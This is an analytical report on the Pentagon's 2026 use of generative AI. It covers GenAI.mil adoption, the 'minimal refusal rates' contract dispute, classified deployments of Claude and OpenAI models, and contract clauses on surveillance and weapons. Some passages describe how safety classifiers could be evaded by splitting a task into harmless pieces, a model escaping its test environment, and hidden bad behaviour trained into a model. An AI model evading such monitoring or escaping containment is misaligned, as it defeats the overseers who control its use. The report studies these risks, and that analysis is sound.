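More than one million people had used GenAI.mil by February 2026, two months after its launch, according to the Pentagon's announcement *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The total was 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), and 1.7 million by the end of August. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when President Trump's second term began. Some of them used models that the Air Force's research laboratory and other military offices had built.

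These totals include people who tried the site once. Mazol estimated that about half a million people, or about 17 percent of those eligible, used it "pretty much every day" for their jobs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. That figure conflicts with Mazol's total, because the number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the site. Mazol may have been repeating the 1.7 million from the August announcement, which predated any newcomers attracted by ChatGPT and Grok. The officials may also have been counting different things.

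Most people appear to have used the site lightly, at least in its first months. By May 2026, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts and uploaded over 6.9 million documents, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months, or roughly two a week. The true weekly rate was somewhat higher because many people had joined partway through.

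The count of AI agents also requires caution. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that employees had built more than 100,000 agents by April with Google's Agent Designer, which requires little coding experience. A month later, the Pentagon had counted about 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than nine per agent. Many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers soon abandoned.

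The Pentagon's CDAO also says staff have used the site to cut many tasks "from months to days". Counts of users and prompts can't confirm this. Testing the claim would require comparing how long the same work takes, and how many errors it contains, with and without the site.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept published part of a Pentagon contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The document, numbered P00003, expanded the $200 million prototype agreement from 2025. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security uses that rarely refuse requests. OpenAI denies having agreed to this.

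The Intercept's lawsuit had sought only final, signed contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had both signed a separate paper, dated February 6, 2026, agreeing to the contents of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

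OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI rejected the wording, the Pentagon removed it, and the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, also suggested the document might be a draft but could not explain why the government had released it. He promised a full account and then stopped replying. Days later, the government's lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The Intercept had not received the correct version when it published its story.

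OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Contracts go through many drafts, and an office that releases hundreds of pages can easily include the wrong one. The signed paper of February 6 doesn't disprove the explanation, because OpenAI could have signed a version of P00003 without the disputed words. But the government had twice identified the document as final, first by releasing it in response to a request for final contracts and then through its lawyer. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI, which doesn't rule out an earlier contract or similar wording. The final text of P00003 would show whether OpenAI signed the clause.

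The February 27 amendment for classified networks has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it, so the unredacted text does not show what OpenAI later agreed to do. The Intercept's account does not connect these models to ChatGPT Mil.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the government clearly wanted a model that rarely refuses. It is less clear how permissive that model would be. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what the requests are. A model could answer every lawful question about foreign missiles and still decline to help someone make a nerve agent. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. She may be right, but the released text doesn't specify which requests the model should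 accept. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not rank targets for drone strikes, a task an armed force might well want a model to perform.

Khlaaf also objects to companies deciding which safeguards should restrain a state at war, because she considers that the state's responsibility. Her two concerns are hard to satisfy together, because if the company shouldn't set the limits and the Pentagon asks for as few as possible, the limits would have to come from elsewhere, such as legislation.

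### How far the government versions lag

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a rule on "AI model parity". The rule directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. In June, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered national security agencies to close the gap between the models they use and those available to the public.

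The 30-day rule is a primary criterion for choosing suppliers in future purchases, so a company that takes longer may lose the next contract but doesn't necessarily break its current one. The 30 days begin at public release, so the rule sets no deadline for a model that a developer has not released.

The first two products to join GenAI.mil under the new strategy arrived late. The Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI in December 2025 and aimed to deploy Grok in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, but deployment took more than eight months. OpenAI announced its version of ChatGPT on February 9. By June the company expected it to appear in "early July", as Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, but it arrived on August 31, nearly seven months after the announcement.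 ChatGPT was available to the public throughout that time.

Part of the delay came from preparing a secure system around the model. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous" in an interview with Nextgov/FCW. The Pentagon has to find enough computing power, keep track of users and what each is cleared to see, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds this system. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape.

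Much of this work is necessary only once for each supplier, so later updates should be faster. The best public sign of that is that Google's latest model reached GenAI.mil in April 2026, though this doesn't prove that it arrived within 30 days. The Pentagon's launch announcements for ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government did not name a model version, so outsiders can't use them to work out how old the models were or whether the public already had better ones. A model's age alone would not be enough to judge the gap between government and public versions, because OpenAI still called GPT-4o its flagship when it announced ChatGPT Gov, even though the model was eight months old.

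Faster updates could mean less testing. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, including some for security approval, testing and evaluation. The Pentagon could save time safely by approving the servers once and then replacing the model on them. But some tests have to be repeated for every model, because a more capable model may be able to escape an environment that contained its predecessor.

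The rule also discourages customization. A company that only hosts its public model separately can install the next one as soon as the government approves it, but a company that has retrained its model to understand military documents or refuse fewer requests has to repeat that training on each new model and check the results. In 30 days, it may manage only light changes, so an agency may have to choose between the newest model and one adapted to its work.

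Computing power is another constraint. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon did not have enough of it and needed to match the size of the model to each task to reduce running costs. An older or smaller model may well be enough for filling in a travel form.

The Pentagon plans to extend frontier models from GenAI.mil's unclassified network to secret and top-secret networks, where updates have been even slower. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* contrasts the 30-day target for deploying new models with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret cloud, which is not connected to the internet.

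## How models run on classified networks

New models reach classified networks slowly because several organizations have to act first. The developer supplies the weights, a cloud provider runs them on its servers, a contractor connects them to the software that staff already use, and the government tests and approves the result. Claude is the best-documented example because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 and both sides had to describe the arrangement in court. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

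### From approval to replacement

The government approves the company and the computer system separately. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. The system that will run the model is accredited at an impact level. Claude could therefore run on secret networks in November 2024, inside Palantir's level 6 system, seven months before the government authorized it at levels 4 and 5 for unclassified work. Systems above secret come under "level 7", a term that Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as semi-official. Until the government gives its approval, the developer controls the weights, nobody has sent the model a classified prompt, and the government can stop the project by refusing.

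The developer then hands over a copy of the weights. In a Pentagon deployment, Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor. The copy sits in a government cloud, a group of data centers that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for government customers and keeps separate from its commercial ones. The company that operates the servers has physical custody of the weights, although its contracts may forbid it or the Pentagon to copy or retrain them. Anthropic's Ramasamy, who built the company's national security team, said in a sworn declaration that the system is "air-gapped," meaning it has no link to outside networks, and that a third-party contractor manages it. According to AIChief's summary of the declaration, Anthropic loses all access to the model once it is installed there.

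Most military users work with the model only through an application. On classified networks, the most important one has been Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, the subject of the 2018 protest at Google, and now combines intelligence from many sources to help commanders follow a battle and direct their forces. Such an application typically finds records relevant to a user's question, sends them to the model with the question and standing instructions, and displays the reply. Whoever runs the application can change those instructions, limit which records reach the model, or connect a different model. Palantir and the Pentagon therefore had far more day-to-day control over Claude in Maven than Anthropic did.

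If an analyst using Maven asks for a summary of two hundred reports about a port, the request goes to the cloud servers and the answer comes back without either leaving the classified network. Pentagon administrators and contractors may be able to read both, depending on their clearances and access rights, but Anthropic can't. The analyst can reject the answer, and an administrator can disable the analyst's account or the whole model. Anthropic can influence the answer only through the training it has already done, which may lead the model to refuse the request.

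Claude Gov, Anthropic's government version of Claude, includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behavior. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The scores could still help an investigator find misuse afterward if someone on the government's side keeps them and is willing to review them.

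Using a model doesn't change its weights, so a deployed copy of Claude stays as it was when it was installed. Anthropic can't patch it like an ordinary program and has to train a new model and supply that as a complete replacement. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. The Pentagon can reject the new model and keep the old one. Apart from the contract, Anthropic's main leverage is that it can decline to supply the next model.

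These details became important because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo on March 2, 2026, that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied in an April court filing that after deployment it had no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, but it is more credible because the Pentagon, which controlled the systems and had a strong reason to contradict it, offered no rebuttal. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

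Other black-box models also carry some risk. Even without remote access, a developer could deliberately or accidentally train a model to behave badly in a rare situation that no tester thinks to try. Testing any company's model before deployment reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its agreement for classified work on February 28, 2026. It said it would keep full control of its safety stack, meaning the filters, monitoring and model training used to prevent forbidden uses. It also said it would run its models only in a cloud, and that some of its engineers and safety researchers would have clearances and stay involved. OpenAI argued that this gave better protection than the approach of other developers, which it said had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

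| | Claude on Pentagon systems | OpenAI's cloud-only design |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the account | Undisputed facts in a court case | OpenAI's own description at signing |
| Where the model runs | On systems that the Pentagon or its contractors manage | In a cloud only; OpenAI did not name the provider |
| Who monitors requests | A monitor whose scores Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
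| What can block a request | The model's training, or the customer's own controls | OpenAI's safety stack as well |
| Role of the developer's staff | Answering feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers "in the loop" |
| Whether the developer can stop the model | No | OpenAI claims a right to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but describes no off switch |

OpenAI says the design will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The verification depends partly on classifiers, filters that separate acceptable requests from suspicious ones. If an official asked a model to compile files on thousands of named Americans, a good classifier might well flag the request.

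Many violations would be harder to recognize. A request to find patterns in a table of phone locations looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio, and the request may not show whether a court has approved the search. An agent can also divide a large task into hundreds of small ones that each look harmless. To catch such cases, a reviewer needs to know where the data came from and what the user intends to do with the answer, and a developer may not know either.

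OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment to keep its models from powering autonomous weapons. It argues that such a weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon or another device in the field. A drone that has lost its radio link could not use a model in a data center. But a drone or missile battery with a working link could receive a target that a cloud model had chosen, without any person reviewing the choice. The cloud-only rule therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but OpenAI still has to rely on the contract, the classifiers and its staff to prevent the others.

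OpenAI's verification also depends partly on the Pentagon, which decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it. On an isolated network, OpenAI would presumably have to get each new classifier through the government's security checks. OpenAI's account does not explain whether its researchers read actual prompts or only alerts, how many researchers there are, or whom they may tell about a violation. Being "in the loop" could mean anything from approving sensitive requests to attending a monthly meeting. Outsiders cannot check these points in the contract amendment because the government redacted the amendment's oversight section. OpenAI was also describing how the system would work before it was running, so its account is not evidence of how the system has performed since.

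A few days after the first announcement, OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before they could use its services. This excluded some of the agencies most likely to handle Americans' communications. But enforcing the restriction inside shared software would require the operator to know which agency each user works for.

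If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more power over its deployed models than Anthropic ever had over its own. It can change the filters between a military user and the model, and a faulty or overly strict filter could block a request during an operation. Michael attributed a similar danger to Anthropic in his memo, three days after the date of OpenAI's amendment. The Pentagon may have judged that OpenAI would never use this power, or the redacted terms may restrict it. A developer can't reliably prevent misuse without some ability to interfere, so a customer who wants reliable safeguards has to accept some dependence on the company that operates them.

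### The eight agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on networks classified as secret or higher. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the systems would combine data and help users understand situations and make decisions. The announcement described all eight as frontier AI companies, although they do not all supply the same thing.

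OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its Grok models, make leading proprietary models. Google also runs a cloud service. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, which provide the computing that other developers' models run on, though Microsoft also sells its own AI tools. Oracle, another cloud provider, presumably has a similar role.

Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished in To Vima. Nemotron's weights are open. Reflection, a startup in which Nvidia has invested, also specializes in open models but had not released any when the Pentagon chose it. With open weights, the Pentagon can retrain a model as it likes, and the developer has even less influence than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considers openness an advantage for national security because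 users can examine a model fully and adapt it to special tasks. The Pentagon would still have to test a model, though, because no one can tell how it will behave just by inspecting its weights.

The Pentagon may have announced some of the deals before they were complete. Its first announcement listed seven companies, and it added Oracle hours later. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that it was also unclear which companies had authorization to operate on classified networks and which were still seeking it.

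The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would become available or what it would pay. In July, Warren (2026) asked for the full contracts and whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. The senator also asked how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a given task, whether it tests rival models against each other, and how it checks AI-generated targeting information. An analyst gains little from access to several suppliers' models if nobody knows which one makes the fewest mistakes on that task.

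Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, expected much of the benefit to come from using the models for ordinary paperwork. She thought access to several models would help staff learn, because they could compare answers and see that the systems differ. She also wanted the Pentagon to train people to avoid automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

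### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, gave the clearest official confirmation of wartime use. In March 2026, Stanley said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The statement does not establish what the products did there.

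In the March memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of their technology during active military operations, even though, he said, their contract clearly permitted it. He said in a later declaration that the complaint concerned a comment one unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The court record does not identify the operation or show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the task's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

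The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials cited Claude's role in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as a flashpoint in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the military had used Anthropic's models in that operation and in the Iran war. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's talks with the Pentagon concerned its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not current operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

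The most serious claims, about targeting, come from anonymous sources. Futurism's *Killer Claude* summarizes a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, gave precise coordinates for missile strikes in Iran and ranked the targets by importance. It also cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to select targets. Maven contains other software, including image recognition, so the Post report does not show that Claude produced the coordinates. Claude may have summarized intelligence about sites that other tools or people had found, or it may have helped rank them. A language model's summary can leave out a detail that an analyst would catch in the original reports. Its rankings influence which targets a commander looks at first, and a commander who is short of time may look at only a few.

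The Pentagon's use of Claude in the Iran operations was consistent with President Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology. His February 27 order told every agency to stop using the technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Some reports, including *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), presented the operations as a breach of the ban.

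### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude when its dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis in February 2026. It was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on unclassified systems but not yet for classified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A senior official admitted that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government tasks. xAI agreed that month to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified networks, but sources doubted it would be an equal replacement, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

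Trump's six-month deadline expired at the end of August. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer also ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. The order applied to defense contractors too.

To switch Maven to a new model, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to an anonymous source cited in Air Force Times. Military staff had used Claude to create workflows, or series of automated tasks, and agents that sifted large amounts of data. Developers were frustrated that they would lose those agents, and a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change. Such tools are hard to move because their developers have adjusted the instructions to suit one model, often by trial and error. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so developers have to test the whole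 sequence again.

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The work was unfinished at the end of August. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of it was complete, that all the work involving Maven and Palantir had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

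On October 5, ten days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools (Spanish version in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The BBC attributed the missed August deadline to Claude's presence in several different systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

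About a week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar knows Maven well, but he also sells it and would be unlikely to disclose that customers had suffered. The delay shows that the change was harder than the Pentagon had planned for, but it does not contradict his claim about operations, since the old model could keep running until the new one was ready.

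The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, may also have been an exception to the removal. In the spring, it was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. The October reports do not make clear whether the agency stopped.

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to remove one supplier's model, during a war and under a presidential order. Finding other companies took much less time. OpenAI agreed to classified work within hours of Trump's order, and the Pentagon had eight companies to announce by May. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from installing and testing the new models and rebuilding the tools that staff had made with Claude. A second supplier shortens such a delay only if its model already runs on the same network and staff have tried their important tasks on it.

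Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off because the weights were on systems it couldn't reach, so the Pentagon could keep using the model in Iran while the two sides fought in court. The delay would have been more dangerous if Anthropic had been able to cut off access. Anthropic also offered to help with the transition. A dispute with a developer that runs its own filters inside the classified cloud could be more disruptive, because the Pentagon might have to choose between losing the service and running the model without the filters.

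Michael has said that relying on any single model is a mistake because the best supplier can change from month to month. He also said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. The Pentagon has published no comparison to support this, and Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo against the company. His comments still indicate that models from at least two developers were working in Maven by September, so the Pentagon could probably drop either developer's models more quickly than it dropped Claude.

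Many of these users, however, still reach models only through an application that Palantir provides. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. If the Pentagon stopped working with Palantir, it would have to replace the software that holds the workflows and links the models to the data, which would probably take longer than changing the model. The Pentagon is nevertheless increasing its commitment to Maven. Its leaders have ordered Maven to become a program of record, an established program with its own place in the defense budget. CDAO, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, is in charge of Maven. In November, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the program, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

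## Who decides what the military may do with a model

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch the model off, so its usage policy bound the military only because it was part of the contract. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to replace such terms with agreements that allowed "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to keep a few red lines, which are uses a company won't permit even if the customer wants them.

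### The Pentagon's case

The armed forces answer to an elected president and Congress. If the chief executive of an AI company decides which lawful operations a model may support, a private person takes over part of a public decision, and voters who disagree can't vote that person out. The Pentagon sees no reason why a software supplier should choose targets when a missile manufacturer doesn't. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in February that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", Bloomberg Government reported.

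Companies can also change their rules without anyone else's consent. OpenAI and Google both dropped earlier promises about military work, and a company can add a restriction as easily as it removes one. An officer who plans an operation with models from several suppliers would have to follow several sets of rules, written by people who have never seen the plan.

The Pentagon's other argument is that a tool must not fail in combat. A model's refusal could leave a unit under fire without information it needs, and the unit can't wait for lawyers to agree on what "surveillance" means. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

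### The companies' case

The companies with red lines accept most military work. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon except on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. OpenAI has the same two red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions.

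They argue that surveillance law has not kept up with what AI makes possible. Much of American privacy law restricts how the government collects information. It places fewer limits on what officials do with information they already hold, partly because sifting it used to be slow and expensive. An agency with a billion location records once needed many analysts to learn much about the people in them. A model can now draft a profile of each person for little more than the cost of computing. Congress never decided to permit this, so a contract that defers to the law relies on rules written before it was possible.

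Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is about engineering. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The objection would lapse if the models improved enough. Aircraft makers similarly limit how much a plane can carry, and no one regards that as meddling in strategy. Legal review can't replace such a limit, because a lawful strike may still hit the wrong building if a model has misread an image. According to the Congressional Research Service, no frontier model is publicly known to be part of an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about future uses.

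The companies can also argue that a supplier is free not to sell, and that a developer that declines a contract doesn't overrule the president because the government can go to a competitor. This argument is weaker when only one company's model is ready for the work, as was true of Claude on classified networks in February.

The Pentagon has the better answer on who should have the final word. Its position that the law should decide is weaker where the elected branches haven't yet set rules, and weaker still where the existing limit is a policy the Pentagon wrote for itself, because the customer then comes close to deciding its own limits. The dispute about reliability should be easier to settle than the one about surveillance, because tests can measure how often a model misidentifies a target.

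The two sides were closer on what the military would do than on who could set limits. OpenAI says the Pentagon told it that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that the Pentagon had no plans for any. If so, a ban would have changed little in practice, but the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier impose one.

### From the January strategy to the signed agreements

Hegseth's January strategy made the Pentagon's position a purchasing requirement. Models had to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department's head of acquisition had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

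The lawful-use term does not settle who decides whether a use is lawful. The agency's own lawyers will usually give the first opinion, and a judge will give another only if somebody sues. Lawfulness is also a low standard for weapons. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, with no higher standard for autonomous systems. Hegseth did not repeal the Pentagon's separate policy on human judgment, but Defense One warned that commanders could interpret the combination differently or choose to ignore the policy.

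Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute, quoted in its *Tech leader*, also worried that the clause might let a contractor use intelligence data for any lawful purpose, which would make it hard to say who was responsible if the data leaked. The strategy gives that reading little support, because it mentions the clause after a sentence about the military's use of models. But Hegseth did not include the clause's wording, and a badly drafted version could cause the problem Dalton described.

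Anthropic was the first company known to have resisted the term. In late February, the Pentagon offered Anthropic a contract that included some of the language the company had proposed on surveillance and autonomy. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic thought the offer still let the department set those limits aside when it judged this necessary. OpenAI then reached an agreement that permits use "for all lawful purposes", with qualifications. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

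xAI and Google also agreed to classified work in 2026, but neither contract is public. Both companies probably agreed to allow any lawful use, since Hegseth had ordered that all such contracts include that term and the Pentagon was in open conflict with the one company that had refused it. It is not known whether either company obtained qualifications like OpenAI's. Elon Musk has long said he opposes developing "new tools for killing people", but his opinion does not bind the Pentagon, and xAI entered the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms.

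### OpenAI's contract, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published two passages of its contract on February 28 and added another on March 2. Most of the February text restates rules that would apply anyway.

The opening sentence of the published agreement text lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The protocols could be a real limit, but the text doesn't name them, so the parties could easily disagree about which ones are well established.

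The contract's sentence on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's red line. The company says it does not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons at all. Under the contract, the model may not "independently direct" them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause has no effect where no rule requires such control. The Pentagon's main policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than human control. A commander might satisfy it by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force", which is similarly loose because a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody reviewed.

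The word "independently" narrows the clause further. OpenAI's part in the drone-swarm contest is to turn a person's spoken orders into digital instructions, which the company considers within its usage policy. The same reasoning would probably allow a model to propose targets that an officer approves a few seconds later. The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same structure and covers only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a human.

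The reference to Pentagon policy means a company could complain if the military broke its own policy on human control, whereas under a bare any-lawful-use term it could complain only if the military broke the law.

The February wording on surveillance in OpenAI's contract adds almost nothing to existing law. It requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other rules for intelligence work. The Pentagon already has to follow all of these. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but almost any official program has some constraint. It bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other law, so it prohibits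 only what the law already prohibits.

The March amendment is stronger. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Because the wording omits "mass", the ban can cover surveillance of a single American and is broader in this respect than OpenAI's own red line. A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", such as records bought from a data broker. "U.S. persons" usually means citizens, permanent residents and some American organizations, so the ban would not protect a foreign student in Ohio.

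Two qualifications could weaken the ban. The first is the word "intentionally", which the next sentence echoes with "deliberate". Surveillance aimed at foreigners routinely picks up the Americans they talk to, and the government treats this as incidental. An official who uses a model to look for a foreign agent in a huge dataset could say that the many Americans in it were not intentionally surveilled, even though the model had examined their records. The clause also doesn't specify whose intention counts. A model working autonomously might look into an American's movements without any official having asked it to.

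The second is the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which introduces the ban and can be read in two ways. OpenAI can say that the Pentagon promised not to spy on Americans and that the listed laws are background to that promise. A government lawyer can say that the phrase defines the promise, so that only surveillance contrary to those laws is forbidden. The second reading would make the ban redundant, and courts generally try to avoid readings that make part of a contract redundant. This favors OpenAI, especially on commercial data, where the amendment is very specific.

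The second sentence also begins with "the Department understands", which records the Pentagon's own interpretation and would make it harder for the Pentagon to argue for a narrower meaning later. A plain promise would have been clearer. OpenAI has described one remedy for a breach, ending the contract, but it would first have to discover the breach.

### One purchase of location data under three wordings

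Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell these records. Suppose a Pentagon office that protects military bases buys a year of them, covering 20 million phones in the United States. Each record has a time, a position and an advertising number that identifies the phone, but no name. The office asks a model to analyze the records. A phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday is easy to connect to a person.

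The law on such purchases is less settled than the law on demands for similar data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements from a phone company, but the case did not involve a purchase. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data that anyone can buy. The comparison below assumes that the Pentagon's lawyers still hold that view and that no court has rejected it. It uses Anthropic's own description of its exclusion of "mass domestic surveillance."

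| What the office asks the model to do | Any lawful use | OpenAI's amended text | Anthropic's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link every phone to a home and a name | Allowed | Forbidden, on the ordinary reading | Forbidden |
| Follow 50 named Americans who protested at a base | Allowed if the purpose is lawful | Forbidden | Unclear, because 50 people may not be "mass" |
| Search all the records for suspected foreign agents | Allowed | Disputed, because the tracking of Americans may not be "deliberate" | Probably forbidden, because the search covers millions of Americans |
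| Count the phones passing a gate each hour | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

If a contract allows any lawful use, the model adds no protection beyond what already applies to the purchase. The request about protesters might be illegal because it would punish free speech, but that depends on the office's purpose, which the supplier is unlikely to know.

OpenAI's text improves on its February wording by forbidding the most obvious kind of abuse. It also shows that the parties didn't think the general references to the law were enough to cover purchased data. The office might argue that records without names are not "identifiable". That argument is weak when the task is to identify people, but it is stronger if the model only sorts phones into groups and a human later looks up the names with other software.

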